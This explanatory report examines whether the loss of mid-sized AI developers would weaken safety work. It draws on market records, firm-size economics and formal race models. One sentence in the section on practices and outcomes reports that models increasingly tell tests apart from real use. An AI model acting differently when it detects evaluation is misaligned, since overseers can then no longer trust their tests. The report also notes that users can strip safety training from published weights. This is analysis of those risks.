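# Safety consequences of a missing middle tier among AI developers

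## Three tiers of AI developers and four claims about safety

A few laboratories spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single general-purpose artificial intelligence model, while small teams adapt models that others trained and post the results online for anyone to download. Some commentators think that few developers will survive between these two groups. If they are right, safety could suffer, because mid-sized companies may do work that neither group does well: testing models, employing safety researchers, giving lawmakers a realistic idea of what a rule costs, and passing good practice down from the largest firms. No study has tested this possibility directly. The relevant evidence comes from market records, economic models, scorecards of developers, staff counts, laws, and research on older industries such as drugs and software.

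### Models, weights and the frontier

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from translating a letter to writing software. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers make one. The expensive stage is pre-training, in which developers run a vast amount of text, images or audio through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model. Post-training then shapes the base model for use, with less computing power ("compute") and a lot of human labour. A leading model built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. People in the field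 call the most capable current models "the frontier".

Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, which is then called closed. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. This lets small teams enter the field, because they can fine-tune published weights, or train them a little further on their own material. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger models. Publication is irreversible, and a user who has the weights can remove safety training far more easily than a customer of a closed model. By early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

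### The tiers, and a company that fits two of them

A giant lab trains models at or near the frontier and has revenue or backing in the billions of dollars. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. Its stock-market filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A mid-sized developer trains its own general-purpose models with roughly 50 to 1,000 staff and far less money than a giant lab. The French company Mistral is a likely example. A small open-weight project is a small team or volunteer group that trains, fine-tunes or repackages models and publishes the weights. BigScience, the volunteer research collaboration that built the BLOOM model, is one of the more ambitious examples.

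Revenue, staff, training compute and the ability to train a base model are all possible ways to sort developers, but each has a weakness. Revenue misses firms that rely on investors' money. Staff counts miss volunteers and are a poor measure of a business whose main expense is chips. Training compute is closer to what matters, but outsiders often have to guess at it, and developers can now also make a model more capable by using more compute when it answers a question. Whether an organisation trains its own base models is at least a yes-or-no test, and it separates developers from repackagers, but BigScience passes it without being a mid-sized company.

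Different measures can put Mistral in different tiers. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. That much funding makes it a giant, but €3 billion is far less than Anthropic's half-year revenue, and by that comparison Mistral is mid-sized. It is also hard to place at the frontier. Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leaders on the hardest work, and five Chinese models as the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to competing models. Mistral is on neither list. Because the middle tier may have only a handful of members, reclassifying one such company can change whether the tier counts as missing.

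Minevich, an investor writing an opinion piece, uses "death zone" for any model, product or corporate strategy that is neither clearly the best nor clearly the cheapest. He cites OpenRouter figures in which Anthropic handled about 12% of the traffic and took roughly half of the spending, while Chinese models, mostly cheap, carried more than 60% of the traffic. These figures are evidence of a gap between products, not between firms, since a mid-sized company can sell the cheapest model. Publishing weights doesn't make a developer small either, since Alibaba and OpenAI have both done it.

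### Where the "missing middle" comes from

The phrase "missing middle" comes from development economics. In *Manufacturing Firms in Developing Countries*, Tybout (1999) reviewed two decades of research on factories and described a dual structure, in which many workshops with one to four workers operated alongside a few large modern plants making similar goods. In the poorest countries, the size distribution dropped sharply at 10 to 49 workers.

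One explanation is that governments in these countries tend to tax and regulate only the firms that are big enough to notice. The most talented owners grow large anyway, because the extra profit more than covers the cost, while the less talented stay tiny and unregistered. In Tybout's words, "it never pays to be just large enough to attract enforcement". In Cameroon in the early 1990s, for example, small firms avoided tax, large ones had the influence to obtain special treatment, and mid-sized firms bore the heaviest burden. Tybout also listed causes that have little to do with size-based rules, including poor transport that keeps markets local, customers who mostly buy simple goods, and a shortage of long-term finance.

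Chang-Tai Hsieh and Benjamin Olken disputed the idea in *The Missing "Missing Middle"* (2014). They checked whether the distribution of plant sizes in India, Indonesia and Mexico had two peaks, one among small plants and one among large. They found no second peak and concluded that the missing middle was a misconception. In *The Missing Middle, Revisited* (2014), Tybout replied that this was the wrong test, because a distribution can have a single peak and still contain fewer mid-sized firms than it would in an economy without distortions.

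Tybout measured such a shortfall against the Pareto distribution, which economists often use to approximate firm sizes. In this distribution, the share of plants with at most x workers is F(x) = 1 − x^(−k), where a larger k means smaller plants overall. Plants with between a and b workers should then employ a share of the workforce equal to a^(1−k) − b^(1−k). Tybout picked the best-fitting k for each country and compared the predicted shares with the real ones. For India in 2011, k was 1.39, which gives a predicted share of about 19% of manufacturing workers in plants of 10 to 49 people. The actual share was about 11%. Indonesia had a shortfall of similar size, Mexico had a small one, and the United States had a surplus of 13 percentage points. The result depends partly on which plant sizes count as the middle. With a middle of 50 to 200 workers, India's shortfall shrank to about three points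 (on slightly older data), and China, still poor in 2004, had a surplus of 15 points.

Later work showed that whether the middle appears to be missing can depend on which firms are counted. *Deconstructing the Missing Middle*, by Abreha, Cirera and colleagues, used censuses of four African countries that included unregistered businesses. It found that the middle was missing from the distribution of workers across firm sizes, mostly because there were so many informal firms. According to a World Bank summary, new firms did not show the gap. It appeared as firms aged, because informal businesses stayed small while registered ones grew out of the middle. *Distortions, Informality, and the Firm Size Distribution* (Abreha, Cirera and colleagues, 2025) found that the sizes of registered firms in Cameroon, Ghana and Rwanda closely resembled those in the United States.

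The same dispute arises for AI. There are too few large model developers to fit a Pareto curve with much confidence, so there is no agreed figure for how many mid-sized ones to expect. *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics paper on the market for these models, identifies significant economies of scale and scope, which could keep that number small without any fault in policy. As in the African result, the size of the middle also depends on who is counted. A census that includes every hobbyist who has posted a fine-tuned model will show a vast bottom tier and almost no middle, while a census of organisations that train their own base models may show nothing unusual. For AI, the sensible meaning of "missing middle" is the weaker one that Tybout defended, that there are fewer mid-sized firms than one would expect between the very large and the very small, whether or not the distribution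 has two peaks.

### Four claims and their rivals

There are four arguments that safety work is worse if the middle tier is thin in that sense. Each argument fails if any of its premises is false.

The argument about evaluation capacity goes like this:

1. A dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could do something severely harmful such as aiding a cyberattack, takes skilled staff, compute and close access to the model.
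2. Giant labs have all of these, but they also have a commercial reason to test lightly and report little.
3. Small open-weight projects can rarely afford serious testing.
4. Mid-sized developers can afford some testing, and have the skill to check what the giant labs publish.
5. So a thinner middle means less testing, and fewer people able to check it.

*Beyond Monoliths (2025)*, a position paper in favour of combining many specialised models, supports the premise about giant labs: frontier companies "face real incentives to under-evaluate and under-report potential risks". But a mid-sized company faces the same incentives. It has less cash, so a delayed release may hurt it more.

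The opposing view is that fewer capable developers are easier to oversee. A government institute with thirty testers can get to know three labs better than thirty. But if open-weight models follow the frontier within a year, there could be many capable developers even with only a few giant labs. And the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that heavy reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, so a fault in one can affect hospitals and banks at the same time. More developers would reduce that risk, though perhaps not in proportion to their number, since Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. Open weights also let outside researchers test a model without help from a mid-sized company.

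The claim about safety employment concerns the number of employers more than the number of jobs:

1. Much safety research needs access to capable models and to the people who build them.
2. Small projects seldom pay salaries, so most of this work happens at giant labs and mid-sized developers.
3. Employers influence which questions their researchers pursue and what they publish.
4. So a thinner middle leaves fewer employers shaping the field's questions, and fewer places to go for a researcher who falls out with one of them.

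Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that Anthropic's founding stemmed from a disagreement over safety, and that even the smartest approach will now fail without billions of dollars in infrastructure. Leaving on principle to start a rival has become much more expensive. However, safety researchers may do the most good inside giant labs, where they work on the most capable models with budgets that no mid-sized firm can match. Two people at a weaker developer might add very little. Universities, non-profit groups and government institutes also employ safety researchers and may offer them independence, though less often access to the most capable models.

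Compliance is the odd one out, because here cause and effect can run in either direction:

1. Much of the cost of safety is fixed. A set of tests or a compliance officer costs about the same whether a firm has 100 staff or 10,000.
2. Lawmakers design rules around the firms they can see.
3. If they see only giants and tiny projects, they will write heavy duties for the giants and exemptions for everyone else.
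4. So a firm growing through the gap meets the full cost all at once, at a size where it cannot spread it.

Tybout described the reverse process, in which regulation falls hardest on moderate-sized firms and so keeps the middle thin. Both processes may occur, and they could reinforce each other. But finding awkward rules and few mid-sized developers in the same country would not show which came first. There is also a good case that a missing middle makes regulation easier. A threshold rule, which imposes a legal duty only above a set level of revenue, staff or training compute, works best when there is a wide gap in which to draw the line. If no firm is near the line, no firm has a reason to shrink or stay small to avoid the duty. On this view, the misfit harms only companies that do not yet exist, so the harm is easy to overlook and hard to prove.

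The last claim is about norm diffusion, the spread of a practice from the firms that began it to others that nobody forced to adopt it:

1. Costly safety practices begin at firms that can pay to invent them.
2. Firms copy most readily from others with similar means.
3. Mid-sized developers cut the giants' practices down to a smaller budget, which gives small projects something they can copy.
4. So with a thinner middle, good practice spreads slowly beyond the top.

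Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a policy on how the developer tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. The count does not show whether these frameworks spread to smaller developers through mid-sized firms, and the premise that developers copy similar firms is the one that most needs evidence. A few giants may agree on a norm faster than many firms would. Extra competitors could even erode the norm, since a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Small projects may also get their norms from open-weight models, which Minevich argues carry their makers' safety norms abroad. That route is unreliable because users can easily remove a model's safeguards.

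### Practices, outcomes and what replaces a lost firm

All four claims concern safety practices: running tests, employing researchers, obeying rules and adopting policies. Safety outcomes are the harms that occur or are avoided, such as a crime that a model helped somebody commit. Practices are a weaker guide to outcomes than one would like. According to Bengio and colleagues, evidence that risk-management practices work in the real world "remains limited", partly because incident reporting is patchy. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves afterwards, and models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. So if losing mid-sized developers cut the number of evaluations by a third, that alone would not show that anyone was less safe. Conversely, a mid-sized developer with an impressive published policy and poor safeguards would make the industry's practices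 look better while adding to the danger.

The size of any harm also depends on what happens to a mid-sized developer that doesn't stay independent. A giant lab might, for example, absorb a developer with 200 staff, eight of whom work on safety. It could buy the firm or use a reverse acquihire, in which the large company hires the leading staff and licenses the technology without buying the firm. Axios described acquisition as a possible outcome for promising start-ups that lack resources. If the eight safety staff move too, they may well continue their research, perhaps on stronger models, but there would be one fewer separate employer with its own view of what to study and publish.

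The firm might instead break up into small projects. Its published weights would stay in circulation, because nobody can withdraw them, but the staff it paid to do the testing would be gone. The claims about evaluation and employment are most plausible in this case.

The middle tier may also lack companies because nobody founded them. Market records will show absorptions and break-ups, but not companies that never existed. The African studies suggest a partial check, comparing the sizes of new entrants with those of older firms. A gap already present among entrants would point to the cost of getting started. A gap that appears later would mean that small firms are failing to grow, that mid-sized ones are closing or selling up, or that successful ones are outgrowing the middle tier. Anthropic, for example, was once a small company, and a simple count of mid-sized developers would record its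 growth into a giant as a loss to the middle tier.

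## Market records: how far the middle tier has thinned

Economists have good reasons to expect few mid-sized AI developers, and since 2024 several have sold their businesses, shrunk or combined with others. A few others have grown so fast that they may no longer belong in the middle tier.

### Why size pays

*Concentrating Intelligence*, a November 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, breaks down a developer's costs. Pre-training is expensive but happens only once per model. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and running it costs very little per answer. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A developer with a million customers would have to recover $130 from each of them, while one with 100 million would need only $1.30. A large developer can also spread the cost over many kinds of customer, because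 a single model can plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice.

The same logic limits how many developers can stay at the frontier. Suppose all developers together earn M dollars a year after running costs, and each must spend F dollars a year to keep its model competitive. Then at most M/F of them can break even. If M is $10 billion and F is $1 billion, there is room for ten. If F then triples while M only doubles, there is room for six. Korinek and Vipra reported that spending on compute for frontier models had grown about threefold a year. They saw this as pushing the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several. But M was growing too, and they left open whether F or M would grow faster.

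Anthropic's first-half revenue has risen 14-fold in a year, far faster than training costs. Growth at that rate across the whole market would have made room for more frontier developers, but this was one company's growth, and a bigger market does little to help a mid-sized firm whose customers prefer the leader.

Large companies also have an advantage in data. Google can train on YouTube and Meta on Facebook, while many other sites now block the crawlers that collect text for training. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. A developer can have a model generate training text instead, but that takes compute, which smaller firms lack.

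Skilled researchers like to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to lure them away. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, considers talent a bigger obstacle than money. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026), by Nathan Lambert, quotes him on this. According to Patel, the best people mostly work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the others are "split across a hundred different startups". Lambert, a researcher who has helped build open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, also reports that start-ups whose business is running models for customers struggle to get enough chips because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much capacity.

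If costs keep rising at this rate, even some of the largest developers may drop out. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, a blog post by tmychow, starts from a cost of about $63 million for training GPT-4 and projects a cost of about $19 billion for a leading model in 2028. The data centre for such a run would cost between $152 billion and $304 billion. The post compares this with chip-making, where 26 companies could produce a leading type of chip in the early 2000s and only three could produce its 2020 equivalent.

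Other evidence, some of it also from Korinek and Vipra, points the other way. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, though it had the money to do so. Customers also switch easily: tmychow found that a typical model stayed among the five most used on OpenRouter for only three weeks. The post takes this as a sign that a niche won't protect a small developer, but it also means that leaders have to keep improving to stay ahead. Spending alone doesn't determine the ranking either. Patel noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had regularly fallen behind Chinese developers that spend less.

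### Firms that left the middle

The clearest departures came in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and the start-up received a $650 million licensing deal. Later that year, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy" and suggest that rising investment requirements played an important part in all three. Competition authorities suspected that the Inflection deal was a disguised takeover. Each buyer already had a large cloud-computing business, and so had the compute that the start-up would otherwise have needed to raise money for.

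AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer founded in 2017, has shrunk. It raised $200 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and its staff peaked at about 250. On 18 May 2026 it announced that it would lay off 110 of its remaining 180 employees and stop selling its language models as separate products. According to Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* (2026), the company said that the models were "not a sufficient source of income on their own" and that it would concentrate on Maestro, a system that helps businesses choose the best mix of models and tools for a task.

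Reports differ on what became of the rest. Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reported that takeover talks with Nebius, a cloud company, had ended and that a commercial partnership would replace them. A later Calcalist article, *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*, reported that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for much of the engineering team. AI21 denied that anyone had bought the company. Calcalist also wrote that AI21 would stop developing Jamba, its family of language models, while Globes wrote that the remaining staff would keep improving the models' algorithms. With about 70 employees, AI21 is still mid-sized by headcount. But if Calcalist is right about Jamba, the company no longer counts as a mid-sized developer, because it no longer trains general-purpose models.

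High training costs only partly explain AI21's decline. Its revenue stayed below $50 million a year for several years, and Calcalist also blames a small home market and a habit of running too many product lines at once. The company blamed the war in Israel for some of its trouble raising money. Its shareholders had sought a sale at $2 billion to $3 billion, more than any buyer would pay. A better-run company of the same size might have lasted longer.

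The Canadian developer Cohere and the German start-up Aleph Alpha made a deal on 24 April 2026 that Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, described as a strategic partnership. Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million in financing and will lead Cohere's next funding round. If the partnership becomes a full merger, there will be one fewer independent developer, but the remaining company will be better able to pay for training and, if it chooses, for safety staff.

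Lambert sees another kind of thinning among developers that publish weights. He writes in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* that fewer and fewer of them release base models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can train a base model and publish only the finished product. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, also from Interconnects, he adds that well-known researchers have left two of the main open developers, Alibaba's Qwen team and the American institute Ai2. He concludes that only a group of companies sharing the cost could fund near-frontier open models in the long run.

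### Where the money went

OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. The total includes start-ups outside AI, so the two companies' share of the money for AI developers must be higher. But the figure doesn't show that mid-sized developers received less than before, because a smaller share could still be a larger sum if total investment grew.

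Anthropic's reserves show how far apart the tiers are. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company has raised $141 billion, still holds $131 billion, and has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. In the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing financial notes as Anthropic's shares became more valuable. The loss is therefore not evidence that the largest developers are running out of money and could soon fall back among the rest.

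### Firms that stayed, grew or arrived

Mistral shows that a mid-sized developer can still raise a lot of money. In September 2025 ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led an investment of about $2 billion that valued Mistral at $14 billion. A year later Samsung led a €3 billion round. Calcalist put Mistral's annualized revenue in the spring of 2026 at about $400 million and Cohere's at about $200 million.

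Mistral's success owes a lot to politics. Goldman says governments and companies outside the United States and China want "sovereign" AI that they control, and Mistral's weights let them run its models on their own machines. Mistral has more than 125 large companies as customers. These buyers will accept a somewhat weaker model for independence, so Mistral can survive without matching the leaders.

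The Chinese companies have moved faster. In June 2026, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was seeking a valuation of $30 billion, seven times its value six months earlier (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). In July it released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. That month it also raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of US$35 billion, after setting out to raise $1 billion to $2 billion (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*; the headline uses Singapore dollars). By early August it had reportedly opened another round at a valuation of $50 billion (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation*).

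Moonshot's sales are much smaller. TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元* (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at just over $300 million in mid-June. Investors were therefore valuing the company at more than 100 times its yearly sales, and a valuation like that can collapse if they lose confidence. Moonshot also faces political risk, as a White House official has accused it of training K3 on Nvidia chips that American rules barred it from using.

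Dina valued another Chinese developer, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), at $80 billion in June 2026, when DeepSeek was seeking $59 billion. A fourth, MiniMax, has published its own models since 2025. These firms are plainly present in the market, and the safety scorecards cover how carefully they test their models.

New developers keep appearing, some of them founded by people from failing firms. Amnon Shashua, a co-founder of AI21, started another AI company, AAI, in late 2023, and it reportedly reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2025. Senior researchers also left AI21 to found start-ups. In the United States, Lambert names Reflection and Thinking Machines as newcomers likely to build open models. He calls Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small the best Western open-weight model in some time, although still far behind Kimi. Investors help sustain these developers by funding several at once. Tmychow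 counted seven AI developers in the portfolio of the venture firm Sequoia Capital and thought this a mistake, since scaling would leave most of them worthless.

Governments also pay for developers that a purely commercial market might not support. South Korea is running a large state-led programme, and in Switzerland a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The break-even limit of M/F doesn't apply to a developer that doesn't need to make a profit. But such a developer depends on a government's willingness to keep funding it, and its budget may be much smaller than a giant's.

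The table lists a dozen developers by tier. "Disputed" marks companies that count as giants by investment or valuation but mid-sized by revenue.

| Tier | Developer | Money, staff or backing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | Anthropic (US) | $131 billion in hand, October 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| Giant | OpenAI (US) | With Anthropic, over 60% of US venture money, first half of 2026 | Axios |
| Giant | Google DeepMind (US/UK) | Part of Alphabet, Google's parent company | *Concentrating Intelligence* |
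| Disputed | Zhipu (China) | Valuation of $80 billion, June 2026 | Dina |
| Disputed | DeepSeek (China) | Sought $59 billion valuation, June 2026 | Dina |
| Disputed | Moonshot (China) | $3.5 billion round, July 2026; revenue of about $300 million a year | ChinaTechNews; TMTPost |
| Disputed | Mistral (France) | €3 billion round, September 2026; revenue of about $400 million a year | Mistral; Calcalist |
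| Mid-sized | Cohere (Canada) | Valuation of $7 billion; revenue of about $200 million a year | Calcalist |
| Leaving the middle | AI21 (Israel) | About 70 staff, down from a peak of about 250 | Calcalist |
| Left the middle | Inflection (US) | $650 million licence deal; most staff went to Microsoft in 2024 | *Concentrating Intelligence* |
| Small project | Marin (US) | Research project under a Stanford professor | Interconnects |
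| Small project | BigScience (international) | Volunteers, who released BLOOM in 2022 | None |

Forecasts of consolidation have a poor record so far. In March 2026 Lambert wrote, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, that consolidation would reach closed developers, and open ones "likely even sooner". He argued that very few businesses have a financial reason to give away models that cost billions to build. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, also in Interconnects, he expected the Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money first, perhaps before the end of the year. Within months Moonshot had raised more than it asked for. Lambert may have been early. He expected money troubles to take another three to nine months to show up in the quality of the models, so a developer could already be short of money even if its models had not yet got worse.

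Predictions that the largest developers would fail have been no more accurate. The Axios article suggested in early 2025 that cheap models from DeepSeek might be an "extinction-level event" for the funds behind the big American laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models and greatly increased their revenue.

### Who makes the strongest open-weight models

Giants and mid-sized companies make the open models that matter, not tiny open projects. In a lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert listed 18 key open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026. Six came from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The other 12 came from five younger and smaller companies: Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and MiniMax. Zhipu and Moonshot made all four of the 2026 entries. None of the 18 came from a volunteer group. Somebody else might have chosen differently, but it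 would be hard to find a volunteer model that belongs near the top of the list.

The lecture lists small and non-profit projects separately, as developers of research models. EleutherAI, Ai2 and others publish their training data and code as well as their weights, which makes their models much easier to study. These projects matter to science but don't compete with Kimi or GLM, Zhipu's model family. If the middle-tier companies stopped publishing, hobbyists who fine-tune their weights would have to rely on older models or on whatever the largest developers chose to release.

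A developer that publishes its weights for free can still charge for access, because most customers would rather pay for a cheap service than set up a large model on their own machines. Some licences add another source of income. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3, for example, need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

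The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so the figure depends partly on when it is measured. Several earlier flagships were between two and six months behind at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

Other estimates are longer. Mozilla, using figures from September 2026 or earlier, put the lag at about four months, and Lambert wrote in March that it had always been 6 to 18 months. The estimates measure different things. Lambert thinks closed models are more robust and more useful than open models with the same test scores, and that Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to those scores. Laboratories may also have reached a given score privately before releasing anything. The practical lag is therefore probably longer than 93 days, though even six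 months would leave these companies close to the frontier.

The gap is wider for American open-weight models. The best of them, Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. It comes from Amazon, one of the largest companies in the world, whereas the leading Chinese open-weight models come from companies that were recently mid-sized.

### Which middle is missing

In December 2026, Mistral, Cohere and at least four younger Chinese companies were training their own general-purpose models, and governments and investors were paying for more. The extreme version of the premise, in which only giants and tiny projects survive, was therefore false.

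A weaker version of the claim holds when companies are measured by revenue. Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 amount to about $33 billion a year, roughly 80 times Mistral's and more than 100 times Moonshot's. Companies like Mistral and Moonshot could match a giant's spending on tests and safety staff only by using investors' money. In capability, the middle tier is much closer to the top, lagging by months. By valuation, several firms have outgrown the middle tier. Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are all worth tens of billions of dollars, or hope to be, and some already qualify as giant labs because they have that much backing and models near the frontier. AI21 and Inflection left the middle tier by shrinking or by losing their staff to a larger company. These two kinds of exit have very different consequences for safety, since a company that grows can afford more testing,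 while one that breaks up may do none.

How far the middle tier has thinned depends on the country as much as on the measure used. The claim that the tier is missing fits the United States best, where three independent developers lost their leading staff to larger companies in 2024 and newer developers have yet to produce a model near the top. Israel has lost most of its best-known developer. In Europe and Canada the middle tier is small, but demand for sovereign AI supports it. China has many developers at the upper end of the tier, though they depend on investors who may lose patience and on chips that the American government may withhold.

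These case histories are biased toward newsworthy exits, and better reporting on them wouldn't remove that bias. Journalists cover a $650 million deal or a mass layoff, but rarely a 60-person developer that quietly stops training models. Without a full list of such companies, nobody can calculate what share of them fail each year or whether that share is rising. Firms that were never founded are even harder to count. A researcher who looked at the price of a training run in 2025 and took a job at OpenAI instead of starting a company does not appear in any of these records. The American middle tier may therefore fall further short of what it could have been than the list of exits suggests.

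## Formal models of competition and safety spending

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of how competition affects the care that developers take. These models can't measure the effect in the real market, because most of their numbers are assumed, but they show which assumptions make a field with fewer developers safer and which make it more dangerous.

### Why developers spend too little on safety

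A developer that releases a risky model keeps the profit if things go well but bears only part of the harm if they don't. Economists call the rest of the harm an externality. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) puts this argument in a simple form. If the model is safe, the developer earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain C. If it is unsafe, which has probability λ, society suffers harm D, of which the developer pays L. A developer that has one chance to release the model and cannot test it first will release it when λ < 1/(1 + L). Society gains from the release only when λ < (1 + C)/(1 + C + D).

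With invented values of C = 1, D = 10 and L = 2, the developer will release the model if the chance that it is unsafe is below one in three, but society gains only if that chance is below one in six. Raising L to 5, the right liability under the paper's formula L = D/(1 + C), makes the two limits equal. That liability is less than the full harm because the developer doesn't collect the full benefit.

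Choi and colleagues do not model firm size, but it matters here because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a model does $5 billion of damage, a firm worth $500 million can pay at most a tenth of it, while a giant lab could pay it all. This limit alone gives a mid-sized developer a weaker financial reason to be careful than a giant, and leaves a volunteer project with hardly any. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, which suggests the field underspends, although the survey measured opinions rather than company budgets.

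### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a less capable team can win by taking risks when µ is small.

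A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it does win, the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = µ/(en), or total safety if that number is above 1. With e = 1 and µ = 2, five teams would each choose a safety of 0.4, giving a 60% risk of disaster, while two teams would each choose a safety of 1, giving no risk.

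Armstrong and colleagues plotted the risk for two and five teams at two levels of enmity. The table gives the results of their formulas at µ = 2.

| Enmity (e) | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | Only its own | 19% | 44% |
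| 0.5 | Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster, and so, usually, do more teams. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety (high µ), adding teams can make the race safer. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

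### When only the laggards leave

The table compares races between two randomly chosen teams with races between five. In a real shake-out, the weakest developers usually leave first, so the table's apparent implication that losing mid-sized developers would make AI safer may not hold.

When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends only on ∆, its lead over the second team. The second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − ∆ to overtake a leader whose safety is s. It would rather let the leader win if s − ∆ is no more than s(1 − e), so the leader can choose a safety level of up to ∆/e without being overtaken. Extra teams raise the risk because they reduce the average lead, which is µ/(n + 1).

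Suppose five developers have capabilities of 2.0, 1.9, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, with enmity of 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the risk is 80%. If the bottom three close down, the risk is still 80%. If the second one closes instead, the lead grows to 0.8 and the leader can be completely safe. Removing the bottom three also leaves the risk unchanged in the other two cases, where developers don't know one another's capabilities, provided that the survivors learn only that the weakest have gone. This is because a small cut in safety changes who wins only when two developers are tied for first, and the weakest three never are.

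Where departing staff go can matter more than the fact that they leave. If the second team hires a failed rival's researchers and its capability rises from 1.7 to 1.9, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Deals like Microsoft's with Inflection could have this effect if the buyer is chasing the leader. A mid-sized company that grows into a giant can also make the race more dangerous by adding a close competitor at the top.

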